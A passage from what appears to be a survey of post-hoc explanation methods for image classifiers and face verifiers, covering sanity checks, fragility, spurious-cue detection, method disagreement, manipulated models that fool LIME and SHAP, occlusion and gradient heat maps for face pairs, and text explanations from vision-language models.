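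To explain a decision, their program takes the training images closest to the input in this learned space but on the other side of the decision boundary. It searches the line from the input to each of these images for the point where the classifier's decision changes, repeatedly halving the interval. It keeps the nearest of these points and generates new images near it on both sides of the boundary. The classifier labels these images, and the program then fits a linear rule to the labels. The rule refers to attributes the user has chosen, such as "smiling", which additional small models learn to recognise from annotated examples.

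This shifts the question from the score to the decision. Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that someone refused a mortgage cares much more about what would have changed the bank's answer than about what would have moved the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61. The traveller at the gate likewise cares more about the decision than about small changes in the score.

They tested the method on computer-drawn flowers. Two flat boundaries in terms of petal length, colour and similar quantities determined each flower's class, so the correct weights were known. For comparison, they ran a variant of LIME with the same learned space and attributes. Over 50 images, the similarity between the fitted weights and those of the nearest true boundary (1 means identical directions) averaged 0.86 for the new method and 0.57 for the LIME variant.

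The result for real faces was less clear. The test on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, used a network that separates smiling women from everyone else. This network classifies single photographs and does not perform verification. Over 30 photographs, the average distance to the boundary was 2.0 along the new method's direction and 2.1 along the LIME variant's. Both methods showed that the network responded to open mouths and blur, as well as to smiles and sex. A heat map could not have shown the effect of blur, because blur has no location in the picture.

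The approach depends on the autoencoder and the annotations. For 9% of the CelebA test photographs, the classifier gave a different answer for the rebuilt image than for the original, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues explained only the other photographs. They also warn that if all the men in the annotated photographs have short hair, the attribute "male" will partly measure hair length.

Moving the line to a better location does not remove the problem of curvature either. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when x₁² + x₂² is above 1.5. The boundary point nearest to (1, 0) is about (1.22, 0). The boundary runs parallel to the x₂ axis there, so a line fitted at that point again gives x₂ no weight. Yet raising x₂ alone by 0.71 would change the answer.

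### When masking cannot find a simple explanation

A simple explanation may not exist, and even if one does, random masks may not be enough to find it. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats each run of the model on a masked image as a message over a noisy line, which can carry only a limited amount of information about the explanation.

Suppose that k out of d patches matter and the task is to find out which. There are C(d, k) possibilities, so identifying the right one takes log₂ C(d, k) bits. For 10 patches out of 50 this is 33 bits, and for 10 out of 1,000 it is 78. If one run supplies at most c bits, the number of runs T has to satisfy

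T × c ≥ log₂ C(d, k)

Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if more than c bits are needed per run, the probability of naming the wrong set of patches approaches 1 as the task and the number of runs grow together. This holds however the masks are chosen and the outputs analysed. Below the limit, a search through all possible sets succeeds with enough runs. In a simulation with 2 relevant features out of 12, such a search succeeded close to the limit. Lasso, the kind of regression that LIME uses, needed more runs, and ordinary least squares, which resembles Kernel SHAP, needed the most.

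Another test used a photograph of an astronaut and replaced the model with a function that added up the brightness inside a rectangle around the face, then added noise. The correct explanation was therefore "the face". With 300 runs, the recovered map matched the face well when the number of patches was well below 150, but the match collapsed as the number approached 300. This is partly because 300 equations cannot determine more than 300 unknown weights. The information limit is more general than this algebraic one, because it also applies to methods that assume only a few patches matter.

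A face verifier normally gives the same output each time it receives the same pair, so random noise is not the main concern. If its score were exactly a weighted sum of d patches, d + 1 well-chosen masks would be enough to calculate every weight. Karakaya and Ercetin therefore ran another simulation without noise and added interactions between pairs of patches to the weighted sum. Once the interactions were about as strong as the sum, neither Lasso nor a regression on all patches could reliably find the patches that mattered in the sum.

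## Experiments the early methods failed, 2018 to 2022

Nobody knows in advance what the correct heat map for a deep network looks like, so researchers tested the explanation methods indirectly. They changed the network, the photograph or the training data in ways that a good explanation should either reflect or ignore. The popular methods failed many of these tests, although some of the failures turned out to be partly due to flaws in the tests.

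### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew its heat maps again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that looks the same afterwards cannot depend on that learning. In Inception v3, an object-recognition network, they randomised 17 blocks of layers one after another, from output to input. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

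Plain gradients changed in both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the regions that raised the score. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network, but many viewers would accept its outline of the eyes, nostrils and lips in a portrait as the explanation of a face match.

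With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been scrambled, but the signs of the attributions became random almost at once. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by its brightness, so the photograph can still be seen in the attributions. If two pixels have brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1 and the slopes are random, the brighter pixel's attribution will typically be nine times as large in magnitude, whatever the network has learned.

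In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the result depends on the task. When an image contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and a correct map would then look the same for both. They built tasks in which the trained network has to ignore something. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one, so it passed the test on this task. They accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they think the test is too weak to choose between methods.

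A more technical objection concerns the way the test compares two maps, A and B. A common measure, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero. As Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, a method that produced pure noise would therefore get an excellent result. They add that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output whatever lies above them, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after. When they covered the highest-ranked regions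 with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat both plain and integrated gradients.

Researchers still use the scrambling test, and recent results support its main finding but weaken the case for using it to rank methods. *FedXCrop* (2026), which detects crop diseases from photographs of leaves, compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the pixels identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. After the researchers scrambled the final classifier, the correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when they scrambled earlier layers too. SmoothGrad also pointed at diseased spots more often, so a user who judged the maps by location would have preferred the one that depended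 less on what the classifier had learned. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), a newly proposed method gave practically the same map after scrambling, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

The choice of measure can decide the outcome. By cosine similarity, one map in *qZACH-ViT* (2026) looks like a clear failure, because it scored 0.963 against its original after complete scrambling. But only 10.9% of its top tenth of patches were the same as before, about what chance would give. *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately leaves out the structural similarity index, citing Binder and colleagues.

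### Photographs that look the same

A traveller would expect the same explanation for two nearly identical photographs taken a second apart. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to an image that people cannot see and that alter the heat map without changing the network's answer. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one photograph, the changes moved the highlighted area from a lorry to a cloud above it. They found such changes for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference image back through the network.

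Even with random noise of the same size, the original and noisy photographs shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. That figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the noise mostly rearranged small groups of pixels and kept the map's overall shape, while the deliberate changes moved the whole highlighted area. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate, but it was still vulnerable.

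The explanation lies in the curvature of the network's score. A linear score has the same slopes everywhere, so no change to the photograph can alter them. Take instead a score g(w · x), a weighted sum of the pixels passed through a curved function g. If the photograph changes by a small amount δ, every slope changes by the proportion

(w · δ) × g″ / g′

where g′ and g″ are the first and second derivatives of g. The factor w · δ can be large even when no single pixel changes much. Suppose w has length 1, its entries are all equal in size, and each pixel value moves by 0.01 in the direction of its weight. With the 37,632 values of an aligned face photograph, w · δ is 0.01 × √37,632, or about 1.9. In this simple model all slopes change by the same proportion, so the order of the pixels survives. A network with several layers can also change the order.

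Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the method. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both photographs, and the two maps differ because the network behaves differently at each. That defence of the method is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a reason that still holds for the next photograph. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) takes a middle position, that stability depends on the network and the method together, and cites chest X-ray research in which heat maps were more useful with one network architecture than with another.

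If the problem lies in the network, training it differently might help. Ghorbani and colleagues cite research from 2017, including work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, in which networks that resist small perturbations were also easier to interpret. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised steep gradients during training, which makes the network less sensitive to faint speckle and so reduces the speckle in its gradient maps. The result is encouraging for engineers about to train a face verifier, but the clearer map describes the retrained network, not the one already installed at the gate. A map can also become easier to read without better showing how the network responds to larger changes, such as a wider mouth.

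### Finding a planted fault

One way to know what a network's decisions depend on is to build that dependence into its training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

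The researchers compared the heat maps with an ideal map that covers the background and leaves out the animal. For 13 of the 15 methods, including LIME and SHAP, the structural similarity to the ideal map was between 0.44 and 0.70, while random maps scored almost zero. With a looser standard, based on each method's own map of the empty background, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98.

The maps helped people less than these numbers suggest. In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. When they saw gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Some participants would still have recommended the faulty model, even though most said that the map did not highlight what they had expected. Participants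 rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not know which false cue to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three cues to a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class.

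When the X-ray contained the tag, the maps highlighted it. For the network that estimated age from hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to a map of the tag alone was between 0.65 and 0.81. But maps for a sound network, which did not use the tag, also highlighted it, with similarities between 0.46 and 0.61, so a bright patch over the tag was weak evidence that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

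On X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced maps for the faulty network that were only weakly similar to those for the sound network, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. The fault had left some trace in the maps, but an engineer who has only the faulty network cannot make this comparison.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate networks on the same 1-to-5 scale, after warning only some of them that a false cue might be present. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly an output responds to a concept the user supplies, and a method that lists influential training images. The control group saw only predictions.

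| Median rating | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty network, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it.

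This fits with LIME's success in the husky experiment, where the snow was visible and nearly half the students had already suspected the background. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a user study in which heat maps helped people understand an image classifier but gave them little help in predicting its output on new images. Heat maps seem best suited to confirming a suspicion about something visible. Suppose most genuine pairs in a face verifier's training data came from the same camera, and the network learned to recognise that camera's blur. An engineer who suspected this could test it by blurring photographs, but one who didn't would probably see only faces with highlighted eyes in the heat maps.

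### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when the methods picked different top features, ranked features in a different order or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME's weights and Shapley values are on different scales. One data scientist described a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy in favour of the refusal and another counted it against.

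Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. When the methods ranked the 11 words that mattered most to a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of those words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels. On tables, the methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression, a nearly linear model.

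In a separate survey, the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that most of these conflicts are only apparent, because two methods that measure different quantities need not agree. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values correctly give different attributions for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. The paper recommends checking that both methods use the same output, features and baseline, and that neither has a large approximation error, before concluding that they disagree. This narrows the finding, but users must still choose which quantity to measure.

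Other recent work suggests that the choice of method is hard to avoid. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes, and tested the faithfulness of each method by changing the stop it ranked as most important to see whether the network's decision changed. Gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did almost equally well on this test but highlighted different groups of features. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, reports that even a single method can give conflicting explanations when the settings for covering parts of the image change. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where methods agree, and traces disagreement to interactions and correlations between features. Its approach might show a user which explanations don't depend on the choice of method, but it would offer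 nothing definite for the other inputs.

### Models built to look harmless

Unlike the earlier experiments, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) tested deliberate deception. It showed that the maker of a model can exploit the artificial inputs on which these methods rely. These inputs are altered records that often look unlike those of real people, so a program can learn to recognise them. The researchers built classifiers that judged real people by race or gender alone but applied a harmless rule to the altered records.

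LIME and SHAP usually reported the harmless rule. In one example from a reoffending data set, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature zero before the manipulation. Afterwards it gave race zero and an irrelevant feature 0.42, although the classifier still classified real defendants by race. The manipulation worked better on LIME than on SHAP, whose attributions have to add up to a fixed total.

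The deception failed when the program could not tell artificial records from real ones, and both methods then identified race as the most important feature. More realistic alterations should therefore make this trick harder, which is a good reason to generate them with a learned model of the data. A face with grey patches over it is very easy to recognise as artificial. The weakness was still being studied in 2025, when *SHLIME* started from the same manipulation and proposed a defence.

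### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a provider does not need such a trick. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank that has refused someone a loan. The bank has to explain a decision that the applicant may want to challenge, so it has no interest in an explanation that would help the applicant do so. It also chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the model and the reference data, all of which affect the explanation.

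Attributions can change with the choice of method, model or reference data. Four methods produced clearly different attributions for the same person and model. On a medical data set, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain them differently even where they agreed. In a constructed example with two population groups, using one group as the reference data instead of both moved nearly all the importance from one feature to the other.

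A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference data, but the choice of model would remain. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows on 24 data sets that models with the same predictions can receive substantially different attributions, especially if they belong to different classes, such as linear models and decision trees.

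Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Even the simple verifier with three measurements partly supports this, because the nose counted for or against refusing pair A depending on the baseline. A more exact question, such as whether the bank would have granted the loan at a higher income, has a single answer that anyone with access to the model can check. But on a standard credit data set, the researchers found more than 100 different changes for each person that would have reversed the decision. The bank can choose which of these to tell the applicant and still be telling the truth.

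To check an explanation, an examiner must at least be able to run the model on chosen inputs. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly. At a border gate, this would mean running photographs of known people through the verifier and comparing the rate of false non-matches between groups. Such a test can reveal discrimination whatever the operator claims about individual decisions, although it does not give the rejected traveller a reason. Bordt and colleagues still consider post-hoc explanations useful where everyone involved wants to find the fault. Where the provider must have no discretion, they favour models that are interpretable from the start, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had urged for all high-stakes decisions.

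### What a better method might achieve

Some of these failures have obvious remedies, such as keeping the signs of attributions, using realistic alterations and stating the baseline. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes an image classifier whose explanations pass the scrambling test. The classifier's score is an exact sum of terms for parts and pairs of parts. When the researchers scrambled the patterns it had learned for each class, its accuracy on bird photographs fell from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between the old and new explanations fell from 1 to 0. However, the explanation is built into this classifier, so the result does not show that a post-hoc method could pass the test on an existing network.

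Passing one test also proves little, since random noise can pass the scrambling test. The failure of 6 methods, or of 15, cannot rule out success for the next one, because only a proof that covers every possible method could do that. None of these experiments involved face verification, where the score depends on two photographs and an explanation has to account for how they compare.

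## Heat maps for pairs of faces, from 2020

Most early methods explain the score that a classifier gives one image for one class, such as "wolf". A face verifier compares two photographs, and its answer also depends on a threshold that the operator can change. It has no class for the traveller at the gate, whose face was usually not in its training data. The older methods can run on a verifier if one photograph stays fixed, but researchers must still decide what the heat map should show.

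A map for a single pair nearly always marks the eyes and nose, whoever the people are. Such a map may describe the network accurately, but it does not help an examiner who wants to know why the system ranked one candidate above another. *Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) therefore uses three photographs. Its maps mark the parts of a new photograph, the probe, that make it more like one person (the mate) than a similar-looking stranger (the nonmate).

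Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi object in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (2024) that a verifier decides about one pair at a time, without a third photograph. They want a map of the regions the model treats as similar if it accepts the pair, and of the regions it treats as dissimilar if it rejects the pair. This definition suits the traveller better, but it makes the explanation depend on the threshold. If the operator raises the threshold above an accepted pair's similarity, the pair needs a map of dissimilar regions instead, although the network's calculation has not changed.

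### Hiding parts of the face

The simplest way to draw a map is to hide one part of a photograph and see how far the similarity falls. Mery and Morris (2022), in *On Black-Box Explanation for Face Verification*, black out a soft-edged circle in photograph B, compare the result with the untouched photograph A, and repeat this at every point of a grid. The value of the map at a point is

H = score(A, B) − score(A, B with the circle hidden)

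Two photographs of the gymnast Simone Biles had a similarity of 0.5699. Hiding one eye lowered it to 0.4226, but hiding an ear lowered it only to 0.5643. The program then smooths the values and rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so every map has a bright red region, even if no circle changed the similarity by more than 0.01.

Hiding one region at a time can miss the regions that matter most. Suppose a verifier gives a photograph a similarity of 0.25, plus 0.10 if the nose is visible, plus 0.25 if at least one eye is visible. The threshold for a match is 0.40.

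| Hidden region | Similarity | Drop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | | Match |
| Ear | 0.60 | 0 | Match |
| Nose | 0.50 | 0.10 | Match |
| Left eye | 0.60 | 0 | Match |
| Right eye | 0.60 | 0 | Match |
| Both eyes | 0.35 | 0.25 | Non-match |

The occlusion map marks only the nose and gives each eye a value of zero, as it does the ear. These values are all correct, but the match depended on the eyes, because hiding both reverses the decision and hiding the nose does not.

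Mery and Morris also have a greedy version, which leaves the most important region hidden and searches again. It fails here too, because it hides the nose first, and hiding either eye alone then makes no difference. Starting from a black picture and revealing one region at a time does find the eyes, since revealing either one adds 0.25. But revealing fails when the eyes count only if both are visible. Mery and Morris recommend averaging four maps, two made by hiding and two by revealing, which gives some protection against both failures.

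They chose the average mainly because it stayed on the centre of the face, so it is plausible but not necessarily faithful. Their most useful result came from an older, hand-designed matcher, whose maps highlighted covered parts of the face and the grey corners of the picture. Maps that look wrong in this way give an engineer something to investigate.

Knoche and Rigoll slide black squares of three sizes across the photographs, a method that later papers call xFace. They colour a region as similar if hiding it increases the distance between the embeddings, and as dissimilar if hiding it reduces the distance. The maps depended strongly on the size of the square, and also on its colour. The forehead tended to come out as similar, which they attributed to a lack of information there. An operator could easily mistake this result for evidence that the two foreheads match.

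CorrRISE, the method of Lu and colleagues, hides several regions at once. It makes 500 random masks, each with ten squares of 30 by 30 pixels, lays each one over one photograph and records the similarity to the other. It then correlates the masks' values at each pixel with the 500 similarities. Pixels with a positive correlation, meaning that the similarity tends to be higher when they are visible, go into the similarity map, and those with a negative correlation go into the dissimilarity map.

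Some random masks cover both eyes, so CorrRISE can find regions that matter only together. How well it does this depends on how much the masks hide. In the example above, if each region is visible with probability q, leaving the left eye visible raises the average similarity by 0.25 × (1 − q). When half the regions are visible, this is 0.125, so each eye ranks above the nose, which scores 0.10. When 90% are visible, it is only 0.025, and the nose ranks first again.

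Lu and colleagues mask only one photograph at a time, because a verifier will accept two unrelated faces as a match if both have the same mask. This casts doubt on one of Knoche and Rigoll's three variants, which hides the same place in both photographs.

### Tracing the similarity back to the pixels

Hiding regions is slow, which matters at a border gate. Mery and Morris needed one to six minutes per pair, and xFace runs the network 2,260 times for one explanation. In *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) measured about 12 seconds for an xFace map and 0.24 seconds for their own method, xSSAB, which uses gradients.

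xSSAB starts from the contribution of each embedding coordinate to the cosine similarity and compares it with an equal share of the threshold. Take the two embeddings of three numbers whose coordinates contributed 0.22, 0.22 and 0.44. With a threshold of 0.8, each coordinate's share is 0.27, so the third coordinate counts as an argument for a match and the other two count as arguments against. The method follows the gradient from each group back to the pixels, ignores the signs of the slopes, and subtracts the map of the arguments against from the map of the arguments for.

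Lu and colleagues refined this in feature-guided gradient backpropagation (FGGB). They draw a separate gradient map for each coordinate and scale all the maps to the same size. They then add the maps up, weighting each by how far its coordinate's contribution lies above or below its share of the threshold. Positive totals form the similarity map and negative totals form the dissimilarity map. The scaling keeps an important coordinate from disappearing when its gradient is tiny at this photograph, but it also gives a coordinate that barely responds to the photograph as much influence as one that responds strongly.

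Both methods depend on the coordinates of the embeddings, which are partly arbitrary. Rotating all embeddings together changes which directions count for and against a match, so it can change the heat map without changing any decision. The methods therefore violate the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues that two networks with the same outputs should receive the same attributions.

*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) adapts a method for attacking networks and avoids the problem by working with the similarity as a whole. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the similarity fastest, and repeats this 500 times. In each step, the most affected pixel changes by one level on a 256-level scale. The map shows how much each pixel has changed by the end, after some blurring. A second map comes from raising the similarity instead, and neither map needs a threshold. However, an attack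 produces speckle that no real face has, so FAME may show where the network is easiest to mislead rather than which parts of the image its decision relied on.

Zhang and Günther also used FAME to check an assumption behind Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid of values over the photograph, which makes sense only if each cell depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. In their example of a face in profile, this was roughly true of a 34-layer network, but in networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells at the top of the grid responded to the middle of the face. A Grad-CAM map of such a network can therefore put the evidence in the wrong place.

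### Planting a difference

Williford and colleagues built a test called the inpainting game, in which the correct region is known. They took 561 photographs of 95 people and had a program replace one of eight parts of each face, such as the nose or the eyebrows, with an invented one. They then formed 3,648 triplets from these images.

1. The explanation method receives a probe, another photograph of the same person, and a copy of the second photograph with one part replaced.
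2. It marks the pixels of the probe that make it more like the original person than the altered one.
3. The researchers replace the marked pixels with those from an altered version of the probe, which the method has not seen.
4. They count how often the network now takes the blended face for the altered person, while limiting how many unaltered pixels the method may mark by mistake.

A triplet is only usable if the network classifies the original and altered faces as different people. For the ResNet-101 network, this left 543 of the 3,648 triplets. Williford and colleagues explain that most replacements did not change the face enough. This is a reason for caution about explaining a decision by a single facial part, because the network often still classified the face as the same person after the nose or eyebrows were replaced.

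The best method on ResNet-101 was DISE, which covers two small patches at a time with a blurred copy of the photograph. It changed the identity in 44% of cases when allowed to wrongly mark 1% of the unaltered pixels, and in 82% when allowed 5%. The figures for excitation backprop, an established method that traces active units back to the image, were 14% and 63%. Subtree EBP, an improved version, did well on noses but changed the identity in only 6.5% of the eyebrow cases at the 1% limit, against 72% for DISE. Williford and colleagues think this is because the network does not represent eyebrows separately from eyes, so a method that follows the network's own units cannot separate them either.

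DISE has a built-in advantage in this game because it places its patches using a map of what usually matters in faces and leaves out the less important half of the picture. That saves time when the altered part is always on the face, but it also means DISE could not reveal that a verifier relied on the background. The game also relies on the network reacting to the new nose and not to traces of the editing. Its strangers are identical to the original person outside one region, unlike real strangers.

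To build the Patch-LFW test, Huber and colleagues altered pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild to cause errors in face verification. They pasted 27 patches of 16 by 16 pixels into one photograph of each pair. In pairs showing the same person, the patches came from a different person, and in pairs showing different people, the patches made the two photographs more alike. The patches could overlap and covered up to 55% of the picture. An ArcFace network that had an error rate of 0.5% on the original pairs wrongly accepted 66% of the altered pairs of different people and wrongly rejected 61% of the altered pairs of the same person.

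A good map should show where the patches are. If the network rejects a pair, the researchers restore the original pixels where the map shows the most dissimilarity, 5% of the picture at a time. If it accepts the pair, they start where the map shows the most similarity. They then plot the remaining errors against the share of pixels restored. A smaller area under the curve means a better map.

| Map, on the ArcFace network | Area for false matches | Area for false non-matches |
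|---|---|---|
| xFace, first variant | 4.61 | 7.25 |
| xSSAB | 8.34 | 12.64 |
| Random order | 12.96 | 17.01 |

Huber and colleagues call xFace's lead over their own method, xSSAB, slight, but the areas for xSSAB are more than 70% larger. xSSAB is about 50 times faster, and an operator has to decide whether the speed is worth the loss. The researchers also tested xCos, a verifier trained to compare faces patch by patch, and one of its two maps did worse than the random order.

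They argue that a method able to explain natural errors should also find artificial ones. This is reasonable, so a method's failure on Patch-LFW is informative. Success is weaker evidence, because a pasted square with hard edges is much easier to locate than the effect of age or a turned head.

### Deleting and inserting the marked regions

Insertion and deletion curves need no planted difference. For the deletion curve, Lu and colleagues hide the 10% of each photograph that its map marks as most important, then 20%, and so on, and measure the verifier's accuracy each time. If the maps are good, accuracy falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

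In the example with the nose and eyes, researchers following the single-occlusion map would hide the nose first, then one eye, then the other, and the decision would change only at the third step. If they followed a map that ranked the eyes first, the decision would change at the second. Deletion hides regions cumulatively, so it can expose the mistake in the occlusion map.

Lu and colleagues first compared the methods on matching pairs only, since several of them cannot explain a non-match. CorrRISE did best, with a deletion area of 23.3 on Labeled Faces in the Wild, against 35.2 for xFace and 38.5 for LIME. In a later paper, they tested FGGB and included non-matching pairs. They blurred every map before this test because gradient methods mark scattered points and would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

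| Map | Matches: deletion (lower is better) | Matches: insertion (higher is better) | Non-matches: deletion | Non-matches: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 35.8 | 80.8 | | |
| xFace | 25.7 | 86.8 | 75.5 | 92.6 |
| xSSAB | 26.0 | 84.5 | 49.7 | 93.4 |
| CorrRISE | 24.5 | 86.8 | 81.4 | 89.8 |
| FGGB | 24.2 | 86.3 | 44.0 | 93.4 |

CorrRISE's lead over xFace in deletion on matching pairs shrank from 12 points to about one. The blurring and a slightly different network may both have contributed, but the first ranking was fragile either way. CorrRISE is also among the best methods for explaining a match but the worst of the four for explaining a non-match, which is the decision the rejected traveller would ask about.

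It is unclear what a correct map of a non-match would look like, because two strangers usually differ all over the face. Zhang and Günther doubt that "dissimilar regions" always makes sense and evaluate only similarity maps. In their tests on faces with sunglasses or scarves, surveillance pictures and profile views, FAME had the best scores in most comparisons, often by a small margin. With sunglasses and their largest network, for example, its deletion area was 56.1 against 58.4 for CorrRISE (lower is better). On the most distant surveillance pictures, CorrRISE did better, with 51.4 against 52.7.

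All these curves depend on the assumption that hiding a region only removes that region's evidence. But a face with a third of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, and that may be why the verifier's accuracy falls. The tests also favour methods such as CorrRISE, which build their maps by masking photographs, because the tests mask photographs too. So a good score mainly shows that the map predicts what happens when parts of the face are covered, which is useful to know but is not something many travellers would ask about.

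### Explanations in words

A sentence such as "the eyebrows differ" is easier to understand than a heat map. Vision-language models, which take images and produce text, can write such sentences for any pair of faces. But it is hard to show that the sentence has anything to do with the calculation that produced the decision.

The connection between decision and explanation is weakest when one model makes the decision and another explains it. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-4 to explain the verdicts of AdaFace, a face recognition network, and worded the prompt differently when AdaFace had found no match. GPT-4o pointed to meaningful details such as eyelid shape and the bridge of the nose, and in some cases corrected AdaFace's mistakes. Its text may be useful as a second opinion, but when it corrects AdaFace, it cannot explain how AdaFace reached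 its answer.

*VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) connects the explanation more closely to the face network. It passes the embeddings of both faces to GPT-2, a small language model, which writes a verdict with reasons, so the text can depend on what the face network has extracted. But VerLM learned to write these explanations by imitating paragraphs from a Llama model, which described each face separately, then received the correct answer for the pair and wrote a justification for it. Those paragraphs contain no information about how any verifier compares faces.

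The tests measured only how closely VerLM's wording resembled Llama's. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and has a maximum of 1, VerLM scored 0.904 and a simpler model 0.888. Such scores can be high even when the details are wrong, because most of the paragraphs share stock phrases. For two photographs of a bald man with blue eyes, VerLM's output included "almond-shaped dark brown eyes" and a slight variation in hair colour and style. In another example, the output described both people as having a straight nose and then listed nose shape among the differences. Hannan and colleagues leave evaluating faithfulness to future work.

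One model can also both score the similarity of two faces and justify the score in writing. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models this way on 200,000 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The best, Gemma, had an equal error rate of 1.3%, measured at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. MagFace, a specialised network, had 5.6% on the same pairs. But at a much stricter threshold, where only one in 10,000 pairs of different people was accepted as a match, Gemma rejected 21% of genuine pairs and MagFace 6%.

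The researchers then passed the answers of two models to a third, in 48 arrangements, to see whether combining them helped. If the justifications contained evidence that the scores lacked, they should have improved the third model's accuracy, but they hardly did. The lowest equal error rate was 1.17% with the scores alone and 1.22% with scores and justifications. When the third model also received the photographs, the lowest rates were 1.08% without the justifications and 1.06% with them.

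The text seemed to influence some decisions. When one model gave a similarity of 0.95 and another 0.00, a third model that read their justifications usually agreed with the lower score. Swapping the justifications between pairs would have been a better test, because it would have shown whether their content mattered. Even that would only show how the third model used the text, and the first model might still have reached its score for other reasons.

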